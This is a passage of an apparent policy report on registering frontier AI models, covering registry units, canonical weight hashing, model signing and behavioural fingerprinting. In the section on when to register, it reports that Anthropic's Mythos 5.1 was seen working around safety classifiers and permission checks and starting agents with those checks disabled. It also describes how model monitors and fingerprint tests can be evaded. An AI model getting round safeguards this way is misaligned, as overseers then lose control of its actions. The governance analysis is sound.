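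A deployment entry would cover one running service. *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from the model reseller CometAPI, lists four developer platforms, run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The claude.ai app would be a fifth deployment, and every business that builds Fable into its own product would add another. Mythos would add three more, since Anthropic offers it to vetted users, runs its Claude Security scanner on it, and uses it internally. The CometAPI page also lists five settings for how much effort Fable spends on a request. If each setting needed its own entry, the four developer platforms alone would produce 20.

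Only a registry of deployments could record a fault confined to one host, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. But a flaw in the weights would affect every deployment of the model, and an official would have to work out from the separate entries that the faults had a common cause. China's application registrations are the nearest existing equivalent.

A developer entry is the natural place for facts about the company as a whole, such as how it guards its weights and monitors its own use of AI. It would contain none of the test results above. Anthropic, for instance, checks its models' internal work with another model, and it recently upgraded this monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The upgrade affects the risk from every model the company uses without changing the models themselves.

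### The case for regulating developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms make frontier systems, so a register of these companies would be very short.

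Part of their argument concerns compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which performs better when it is given more computing power to answer a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation another model used to write the training data. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

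Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own model. Or a developer might have a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but they could be dangerous if used together.

Tests of Fable 5.1 give this last point some support. The company Trajectory Labs could not get Fable alone to reproduce known software attacks. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working attack by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable, so Fable may have added little. The example also shows a limit of regulating by developer, because an attacker can combine models from different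 companies.

The argument most relevant to identity concerns updates. Requiring full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, but a general rule for what counts as a "new model" could easily miss the changes that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid having to define a new model by requiring a covered developer to report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities found in any of its models. The developer would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called this a new model, an update or a new product. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

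Company characteristics are a good basis for deciding who must report. They are less useful to a court that has to decide whether a safety test from March covered the model that gave harmful advice in June, because the court must determine whether the two models were the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan want company characteristics to determine who is covered, but they accept that some rules will concern models, and they do not rule out requiring records of which model was tested and which was in use. They also think a law could sensibly start with a mixed design, covering any company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold. New York's registration of developers roughly follows this pattern.

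They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the attempt would be obvious. They have no good answer to the second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers might be too small to be covered.

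### The case for entries below the company

Hadfield would require commercial buyers to check that each model they use is registered. This depends on a rule for what counts as a separate model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer not to set.

The power to suspend is the best reason to distinguish between systems that share weights. If Anthropic were the only registered unit, an official who found a serious flaw in Fable would have to suspend the company, and with it every other Claude product, or do nothing. Registering weights would allow a narrower suspension, but it would still disable both Fable and Mythos, which share weights. If each system had its own entry, the official could suspend Fable and leave Mythos running. In June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect made this distinction when it let some trusted US organisations have Mythos 5 back before lifting the remaining controls.

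If a suspension applies only to a system, the developer could rename the product or change a filter and present it as a new system. Registering the weights would make this harder, since the developer would have to name the same checkpoint in the new system's entry. For open-weight models, the weights are probably the better unit, because anyone can remove the original filters and the developer's description of the system may not fit any copy in use.

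### Counting AI agents

Agents fit none of the four units well, because one set of weights can run as thousands of agents that work for different people. The law article *How to Count AIs* starts from the problem of how a court would establish which AI caused an accident. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like a single agent is often several instances running on different models.

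The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity ties every action of an AI to a responsible human. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can influence their behaviour directly when the humans behind them cannot fully control them. A developer register may not supply thin identity, because the responsible person may be the customer who gave the agent its instructions, and that customer would not be in the register.

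To supply both kinds of identity, the article proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would provide thin identity, and incentives would provide thick identity. The AIs would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be coherent units that respond to the threat of damages.

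The thick half of this depends on AIs having stable goals of their own and caring about resources, which is a large assumption to build into company law. The thin half does not need that assumption, and a legislature could adopt that half much sooner.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. An agent would then be more like a registered vehicle than a corporation. Hadfield also wants a public register that connects each agent to an accountable party, but she thinks agents may eventually need to be able to sue and be sued themselves, as corporations can.

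*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers a central register a poor fit for agents that can be copied or retired at machine speed across platforms with no common authority. It proposes letting each agent prove its identity with its own cryptographic key. Hadfield objects to private schemes in general because they bind only their members, so a stranger harmed by an agent would still need a public record. A state could meet both concerns by registering operators, who would then issue keys to their agents, so that the register would not need a new entry for each copy.

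### Linking the records

A registry can combine these units, because much of the dispute is about which of them should trigger legal duties. For each AI agent, Ramil and colleagues link a hash of its model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a delegation from a human who is responsible for it. A model registry could link its entries in a similar way.

For the September release, Anthropic would have one developer record and one record for the new weights. The records for Fable and Mythos would both point to those weights. Fable's record would also point to the current version of its classifiers and to the weights of Opus 4.8, which answers some Fable users. The claude.ai app and the security scanner would have their own system records, bringing the total to seven, including the one for Opus 4.8. A change like the one to Fable 5's covert safeguard would create a new version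 of the system record but leave the weights record unchanged.

Deployments change too often for a central register to track. Instead, the developer or host could keep dated logs of which system version and which weights handled each request, and produce them when an inspector asks. Without these logs, the seven records would show that either of two models could have answered a Fable user, but not which one did.

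Anthropic already publishes at two of these levels. It issues a system card with each model and, less often, a risk report on the company as a whole. The August 2026 risk report describes the company's models and actions as of 15 July, so it does not cover Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. The September system card updates the report's argument to cover them. A register based only on periodic company reports would have had the same gap, unless the release counted as a major decision that needed its own disclosure.

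### When to register

What a registry can list depends on when registration happens. Before training, it can list a company and its plan, but the weights don't exist yet. The EU's notification can come this early, and it contains little more than an estimate of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties will probably arise during training, which is also when capabilities are hardest to measure. A regulator can therefore learn from an early entry that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

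Registration before internal use would give the regulator an actual checkpoint. "Use" is hard to define, however, because developers test many checkpoints during training. One workable trigger would be the first time a model gets access to the company's real code or computer systems for ordinary work. The developer could then file a short entry for those weights and complete the entry if it released the model.

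Registration before public release is the simplest of the three, because by then the developer has chosen its weights and safeguards and finished most of its tests. Hadfield would require registration at this point from developers that seek to deploy a model in the country. She leaves open how to treat businesses that run downloaded models internally, which she thinks depends on how risky those models are. Her scheme is harder to apply when a developer uses its own unreleased model, because no buyer checks the registration and suspending it removes nothing from the market. A regulator would have to give orders to the developer directly.

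A registry triggered by release would also miss part of the history of the models it lists. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used it extensively for its own work. Through monitoring, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its task and had no goal of its own. The registry would have had no entry for the model when these incidents happened.

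If a registry listed only released weights, it would hold some test results from a checkpoint it had never recorded. The experts who tested the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier, "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers this snapshot representative of the final model, but an inspector who repeated the tests on the registered model could not expect the same refusals.

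The largest gap in a registry of released models is any model that never reaches the public, like the one behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over that incident and other alleged cyberattacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the court needs to know which checkpoints were running at the time, such a registry might have no entry for some of them.

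## Exact identifiers: hashes of the weights

The records for Fable and Mythos can share one record for their weights only if that record has an identifier that anyone holding the weights can recompute. A cryptographic hash would work if everyone hashes the same bytes. This takes some preparation, because a model's weights are often hundreds of tables of numbers, called tensors, and the same tables can be written to disk in many ways.

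### Fixing the format

According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), many leading models now come by default in safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* explains that the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers themselves follow the header. The header may also contain padding and free-form notes, which Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* describes as purely informative. The format does not preserve the original order of the tensors, and *ZipLLM* (2025) found that many models store them alphabetically. A developer who adds a licence note to the header, or splits a large model into ten files instead of five, therefore gets new file hashes for the same weights.

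A registry can avoid this by prescribing a canonical form, a single way of writing out the weights that people use only for hashing. An inspector would load whatever files she has, write the tensors out in the canonical form and hash the result. The rule would have to fix:

- the order of the tensors, for example alphabetical by name
- how to write each tensor's name, shape and number type
- the order of the bytes within a number, and whether tables run row by row or column by column
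- the size of the blocks to hash

Safetensors already settles the third item. The rule needs to cover names and shapes because a table with 2 rows of 6 numbers and one with 3 rows of 4 can hold the same twelve numbers in the same order. If it covered only the numbers, two models that compute different things could have the same hash even if the hash function had no flaw.

### Building the tree

The registry could hash the canonical bytes in one pass from beginning to end. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, use a Merkle tree instead, which suits large models better. The developer cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The usual formulas, as code documentation on docs.rs gives them, are:

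leaf(d) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d)

node(a, b) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, ‖ means "joined to", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. If d₀ holds the canonical list of names and shapes and d₁ to d₃ hold the numbers, then:

root = node(node(leaf(d₀), leaf(d₁)), node(leaf(d₂), leaf(d₃)))

The registry would publish the root, which is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the model. The two prefixes distinguish blocks of data from pairs of hashes. Without them, someone could present two joined hashes as a block of data and so construct a shorter "model" with the same root.

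With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, a one-terabyte model has about 122 million leaves and 27 levels of pairing above them. To show that one block belongs to the registered model, the developer needs to provide only that block and 27 hashes, which total 864 bytes. The inspector can then recompute the path up to the root without seeing the rest of the weights.

The registry must also specify how to build the Merkle tree, because different methods can produce different roots from identical weights. When a level has an odd number of hashes, Gan and Ghodsi add a padding value. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the standard for public logs of website certificates, instead splits the list at the largest power of two below its length. Gan and Ghodsi also offer a variant with a separate root for each layer, which is useful when fine-tuning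 changes only some layers. A form that asks only for a secure hash, like the EU's voluntary documentation form, leaves the choice of method to the developer, and an inspector who chose a different one could get a different hash from the same weights.

### What collision resistance guarantees

A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist for SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs and far more possible inputs, but finding one by the best general method would take about 2^128 attempts. The tree is also collision resistant. If two different models had the same root, comparing their trees from the top down would eventually reveal two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value.

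This means that even the developer cannot prepare a safe model and a dangerous one with the same hash, register the safe one, and later claim that the dangerous one is on file. The guarantee holds only until someone breaks the hash function. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a registry entry should name its hash function and allow a hash from a newer function to be added.

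Collision resistance does not make a hash useful for judging how similar two different models are, and a matching hash is not evidence that the model is safe or that its developer tested those weights.

### The cost of hashing

One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. Hashing them at 2 gigabytes a second takes 10^12 / (2 × 10^9) = 500 seconds, or about eight minutes. Two bytes per parameter is more common and takes twice as long. The leaves of a Merkle tree can be hashed independently, so sixteen processor cores, each working at that speed, could hash the terabyte in about 31 seconds if the storage could supply data that fast.

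Measured speeds can be much lower. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, about 0.33 gigabytes a second, a terabyte would take about 50 minutes. Their fastest tree design ran between 11 and 269 times faster on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs the models. The four types of NVIDIA GPU they compared produced identical hashes. But GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested, and it is more than a hundred times smaller than the trillion-parameter example.

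In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), the Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes and can need tens of minutes near a terabyte, while a GPU would need seconds for 100 gigabytes. These estimates are not very consistent with another in the paper, which puts 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each at 50 to 100 hours. That implies 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, or about a minute for 100 gigabytes. Moving the data can take longer than hashing it. They give 32 gigabytes a second for a current connection between a computer's main memory and its GPU, so a terabyte needs at least half a minute on one such link.

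These figures are small for a registry that asks for one hash per version. They matter more to a company that wants to check the weights every time it loads them, which is the use both pairs of researchers have in mind.

### Where exactness breaks

The table compares an ordinary file hash with a hash of the canonical form.

| Change | File hash | Canonical hash | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New note in the header, or a different split into files | Changes | Same | Same |
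| Units inside a layer reordered | Changes | Changes | Same, apart from rounding |
| Weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits | Changes | Changes | Often a slight change, sometimes a large one in refusals |
| Further training | Changes | Changes | Anything from no visible change to a large one |
| New system prompt or filter | Same | Same | Can change greatly |

Reordering is the most awkward case for enforcement. In most networks, a developer can reorder the units in a hidden layer without changing the function the model computes, as long as she reorders the weight tables on either side to match. Someone could use this to pass off a suspended open-weight model as a new one in minutes, and no canonical format based on the stored numbers would reveal it. To notice the resemblance, an inspector would need a behavioural fingerprint computed from the model's answers.

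Rounded copies are easier to handle because their makers usually have no reason to hide the original model. *ZipLLM* notes that many model repositories hold several files that differ only in the rounding method and often derive from the same base model. It suggests storing the base and the rounding settings, and producing each copy on demand. A registry could list each copy's hash beside its parent's hash and the settings. An inspector could then repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, although this works only if the software produces exactly the same numbers each time.

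The registry needs separate hashes for the system prompt, filters and sampling settings. Going by xAI's account, the faulty update of July 2025 would have changed a hash of Grok's system prompt.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model without altering its main file. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + s × B × A,

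where A and B are two thin tables that the developer trains and s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A company can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

An adapter could remove a model's refusals, and the hash of the base model would still match the registry. The entry for an adapted model therefore needs the hash of the base, the hash of each adapter and the scaling factors. If the developer merges them into one file, the entry also needs the hash of that file, since rounding during the merge can make it differ from a file that somebody else merges from the same parts.

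Developers could leave parts out of such an entry. *H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026) studies releases in which every submitted document is valid but a required one is missing. A checker that verified only the documents it received accepted all 36 incomplete releases built for the study. The paper's own system, which derives the list of required parts before the release, rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases. Three simpler methods that also checked for completeness did equally well, so a registry probably does not need the full system. It needs to write the list of required parts itself and reject any entry with a part missing.

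### Models behind a router

A service with a router sends each request to one of several models. The registry would need the hash of every model the router can choose, plus the router's rules or, if the router is a trained model, its weights. A developer could put these hashes in a fixed order and build a second Merkle tree over them, so that a single root identifies the whole set. A sparse model also sends tokens to different blocks of weights, but those blocks belong to one model, so one hash covers them all.

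That root would change whenever the developer replaced a member or adjusted the rules, and it would identify only the set, not the model that answered a particular request.

### Model signing

Anyone can copy a hash, so the registry also needs to know who is vouching for it. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to produce a value that others can check with the matching public key. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key approved exactly this data.

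The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for hashing and signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in a release with its hash, and one signature over the whole manifest. The files can include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The signature is stored in its own file, so publishers do not have to repackage the model.

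Signers can use a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, a software-signing service that spares them from managing a long-lived key. Sigstore has the signer log in through an identity provider, ties the signature to that identity and records it in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model enters the identity and provider she expects. She therefore has to know in advance which account the developer signs with, and a registry would be a natural place to publish this. The package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) classes the software as alpha.

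A successful signature check shows that the files have not changed since signing and that the signer controlled the key or account. It does not show that the signer trained the model, that the model's reported test results are true, or that a company's servers run these files. Because the manifest covers files rather than a canonical form of the weights, splitting the same weights into different files would require a new signature. A registry could adopt the format and also require the canonical root.

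### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its training data and its training settings. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) found that few organisations use these lists, partly because updating them by hand takes work. They also object that a list written by the developer is only a declaration. One proposed template they examined had neither hashes nor signatures.

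The researchers' own solution is a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. The developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the list of hashes. This is stronger evidence than a developer's signature because the signer is neutral and ran the training. However, the prototype accepts no custom code and handles only simple classification and regression tasks, while frontier developers train on their own clusters with their own software. The researchers suggest that secure hardware might later let such a platform run a wider range of code. Until then, a registry of frontier models would mostly receive the developer's own list.

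### Who would sign

The developer would sign the hash of each checkpoint it registers. Its signature cannot cover versions that others make later, and OpenSSF notes that different teams generally train and deploy a foundation model. A company that rounds or fine-tunes an open-weight model would have to sign the new hash together with its parent's. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a single signature leaves it unclear whose contribution caused a fault, and a chain of signatures would at least show who changed the weights and in what order.

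The operator of a hosted service would sign a statement listing the weights, adapters and configuration it uses. Regulators would have to trust the statement unless the operator could also prove that the hashed weights are in use. If the statement were false, though, a regulator or court would have something specific to act on.

The registry would also have to sign and date each entry on receipt. Otherwise a developer could sign a later checkpoint with an earlier date and claim it had been on file all along. The registry could follow the example of Sigstore's public log, which is itself a Merkle tree. If it regularly published the root of all its entries, anyone who had saved an old root could detect whether an earlier entry had since been altered or removed.

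## Approximate identifiers: behavioural fingerprints

Customers of a closed model, and officials without special access, cannot hash its weights file because they see only its answers. A behavioural fingerprint is an identifier computed from those answers. The tester records how a known model replies to a chosen set of prompts, sends the same prompts to the service in question, and measures how closely the replies agree. Models answer with some randomness, so the result is a probability instead of a yes or no. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that the serving infrastructure also introduces variation, which a fingerprint must not register as a change of model.

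### Natural and planted fingerprints

A natural fingerprint relies on habits the model already has. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100, among other trivial requests. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Nobody trained these models to favour a particular number, and a tester can observe the habit without the developer's help.

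To plant a fingerprint, the developer gives the model some extra training before release, so that certain secret prompts produce certain secret responses. If the developer later sends those prompts to a suspicious service and gets the expected responses, the service probably runs its model or a descendant. The method comes from intellectual property protection, where the developer wants to prove that somebody is using its model without permission. It is less convenient for a regulator, who would depend on the developer to plant the fingerprint and hand over the prompts. The extra training also changes the weights, so the developer would have to plant the fingerprint before hashing the weights.

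### Testing whether two services run the same model

In 2024 many companies sold access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, and their customers could not tell whether they were getting the weights that Meta had released. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem. Their test has five steps:

1. *Null hypothesis.* The tester starts by assuming that the service and the reference model behave identically, so that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y. P is the reference model, which she runs herself, and Q is the service.
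2. *Samples.* She takes 25 prompts, each of them the opening of a Wikipedia passage to continue, and collects ten answers to each prompt from both sides. This gives 250 answers per side.
3. *Test statistic.* She compares answers to the same prompt position by position, counts how often the characters agree, and calculates D = (average agreement within the reference answers) + (average agreement within the service's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two groups). If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero.
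4. *p-value.* She pools the answers, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.
5. *Decision.* She rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit, α, that she fixed in advance.

Suppose the average agreement is 0.30 among the reference answers, 0.34 among the service's answers and 0.25 between the two sets. Then D = 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.14. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.14, the p-value is 0.003, and a tester who set α at 0.01 concludes that the service differs from the reference.

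The test wrongly flags an honest service at a rate of about α. Its power is the chance that it catches a real difference. In simulations with α at 0.05, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or watermarked output (biased towards certain words so that the text is recognisable later). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It was fairly sensitive to further training, with a power above 50% after only 42 training steps.

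Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as faithful, and still found that 11 endpoints differed from Meta's release. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

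Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the service is not what its provider claims, although the cause could be a badly implemented setting instead of another model. Failing to reject it is not evidence of identity, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. With this null hypothesis, a regulator could use the test to challenge a registration but not to certify one.

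Legitimate differences between hosts are a serious problem for tests of this kind. Companies choose their own sampling settings and often add an undocumented system prompt. *Forty Questions* (Parikh 2026) cites a study in which an added prompt made Gao and colleagues' test reject genuine models 67% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by treating a range of legitimate settings as honest. It measures how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers alike, and counts the answers that still seem to come from a different model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, but these excluded hosts that used 4-bit weights, documented an added system prompt or ignored the requested temperature (the setting for how random the answers are).

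The researchers also simulated companies that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by the substitute, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and *API-TAIL* never detected it. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions in the main set-ups where the researchers ran it. *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so a regulator could use it on closed models only with the developer's cooperation.

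### Finding out which model is answering

A tester with no particular model in mind needs a different method. For *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) sent eight specially chosen queries to an application and trained a classifier to recognise the model from its replies. The classifier told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, even when the application used an unfamiliar system prompt. They built it for security testers, since an attacker who knows the model can tailor the attack. Asking a model for its name was unreliable; Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, identified itself as GPT-4.

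Parikh's method is newer and simpler. He asked 94 models, including releases from autumn 2026, to name a colour, a poet, a smell and so on in one word, and recorded eight answers to each question. To identify an unknown service, he asks it the same questions and gives every known model m the score

score(m) = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)],

where the sum runs over the service's answers. Here n is how often model m gave that answer before, N is the number of its recorded answers to that question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. Suppose N is 8 and V is 20. A model that named "petrichor" as a smell six times out of eight gets 6.1/10 = 0.61 for that answer, and a model that never did gets 0.1/10 = 0.01. One "petrichor" from the service thus favours the first model by 61 to 1.

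Accuracy in identifying the exact model was 92.5% with 40 answers and 98.4% with 96. In a separate run with 14 of the models and 31 questions asked twice each, accuracy fell from 98% without a system prompt to 89% with an ordinary one ("You are a helpful assistant") and 86% with an invented persona.

These methods try to identify a model regardless of its configuration, but a safety regulator may care about the configuration itself. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), whose two lead authors work at the French government body PEReN, presents a fingerprint that identifies both. It prompts each model to write random-looking strings of two symbols, which models do badly and in characteristic ways. The method was tested on 237 combinations of model and settings, made from 25 open-weight models with different temperatures, system prompts and number formats. With 32 queries, it identified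 the exact combination 77% of the time, compared with 33% at best for an adapted version of LLMmap. It almost always identified the underlying model correctly, and most of its errors were about the system prompt or the number format.

### What survives rounding and fine-tuning

A developer looking for stolen copies wants a fingerprint that survives any change to the model, while an inspector checking whether a company still runs the tested version needs one that changes when the model does. No single fingerprint can do both well. For example, LLMmap usually identified a copy as the original model even after someone had removed its refusals. This helps a developer trace ownership, but an inspector relying on it would usually miss the change.

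Light rounding of a model's weights is hard to detect from its outputs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests on small models, and none could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Richardeau and colleagues identified 4-bit copies 86.6% of the time but 8-bit copies only 60.7% of the time when both ran at the highest temperature and without a system prompt.

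Fine-tuning can make a model's parent harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the true parent first in 5 cases and in the top three in 11. Bruckner found that a heavily retrained NVIDIA model, documented as a descendant of Llama 3.3, answered more like the Qwen models than like any Llama. By contrast, the company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner could not distinguish its answers from those of the open-weight Qwen3 235B. Parikh found the same resemblance but notes that similar answers do not prove descent.

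Planted fingerprints last longer, at least in tests by the researchers who designed them. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the secret responses survived rounding, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on either of two public datasets. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports a planted signal that remained detectable after rounding, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning, though detecting it took about 1,000 queries. Because planted fingerprints last, every later version of a model inherits them. They can identify a model family, but they cannot distinguish GPT-4o before and after an update unless the developer plants a new fingerprint each time.

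### Searching a registry of 1,000 models

Suppose a registry holds fingerprints of 1,000 models and an official finds an unlabelled service that runs one of them. She compares it with every entry, using a test that wrongly matches two different models in 1% of comparisons. The expected number of false matches is

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10.

A fingerprint test might compare a model with a registry of 1,000 entries, one of which is correct. If the test recognises the correct entry 95% of the time and wrongly matches each of the others 1% of the time, it returns about eleven matches on average. The chance that any particular match is correct is 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99), or about 9%.

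Bruckner's method would do worse at its balanced setting, where it wrongly matches 7.3% of pairs of different models and fails to match 7.3% of pairs of identical ones. A search of a registry with 1,000 entries would return about 73 wrong ones. A stricter setting would return fewer wrong entries but miss the right one more often.

Proving that a test is good enough is also difficult. For an average of one false match per hundred searches, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Bruckner made 27,060 comparisons between different models. Even if none had produced a false match, he could only have ruled out error rates above about 1 in 9,000, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). An error rate of 1 in 9,000 would still mean a wrong match in roughly one search in nine. His comparisons also reuse the same 165 models, so they provide less information than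 27,060 independent comparisons would.

The official could instead take only the closest entry, as Parikh does. But this always produces a name, even if the model is not in the registry, and unregistered models are the ones she most needs to find. Richardeau and colleagues tested this situation by leaving a tenth of their cases out of the database. They flagged 41% of the samples from the missing cases as unknown, and 77% of their flags were wrong.

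When Parikh used all 96 questions, every remaining error was between models in the same family. A search that fails to identify the version may therefore still identify the right developer, which is often enough to decide whom to ask for records.

### Fingerprints as evidence in an enforcement case

Many enforcement cases would start from a company's claim that its service runs a registered model, so the regulator could check the claim with one comparison instead of a search. The base-rate problem returns if the regulator screens many companies.

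In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured LLMmap's error rates on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. If 20 companies out of 1,000 were cheating, a regulator using a test with these error rates would catch 19 of them and flag about 29 honest ones, so only about 39% of the flagged companies would be cheating. If half of the companies were cheating, 97% of those flagged would be. Both rates of cheating may be realistic. Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. Two of these resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers best matched a small open-weight Chinese model.

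Parikh examined a more reputable market, the hosts of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. He could explain only two of the other four. One of those two, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 possible matches. He then gathered evidence that did not depend on the fingerprint. When he asked the model its name, it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts, and the provider billed exactly the number of input tokens that Gemma 4's tokenizer produces. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. A few days later the endpoint was no longer listed.

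In court, a fingerprint mismatch seems a good reason to demand the company's logs or weights. It can also support a finding alongside independent evidence, but it should rarely be enough on its own for a penalty. A court should also ask how the error rates were measured. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method that worked perfectly on the data used to develop it. On data held back until the end, the method could assess only half of the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the related ones. A fingerprint also describes the service only on the day of the test, so for an answer given a month earlier the court would still need logs, and preferably a replay of the logged request on the registered weights.

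All of these error rates hold only if nobody is trying to fool the test. A company can disguise a model by imitating another model's fingerprint or weakening the model's own. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites work in which a weaker model passed for a stronger one, and according to *Referential Security*, no method based on test prompts can defeat a provider that has prepared for them. Keeping the prompts secret makes preparation harder but prevents outsiders from repeating the check. Richardeau and colleagues compare their fingerprint to a licence plate, which criminals can forge but which works for most drivers. That comparison is fair for routine monitoring, but in a contested case the court should ask which result the company wanted. A false match helps a company that sells a cheap substitute under a registered name, and a false mismatch helps one that runs a suspended model under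 a new name.

### Fingerprint and hash compared

| Situation | Hash of the weights | Behavioural fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted service | Outsiders cannot compute it | Works with ordinary customer access; identifies the family well and the version less well |
| Leaked weights, exact copy in hand | Certain match | Unnecessary |
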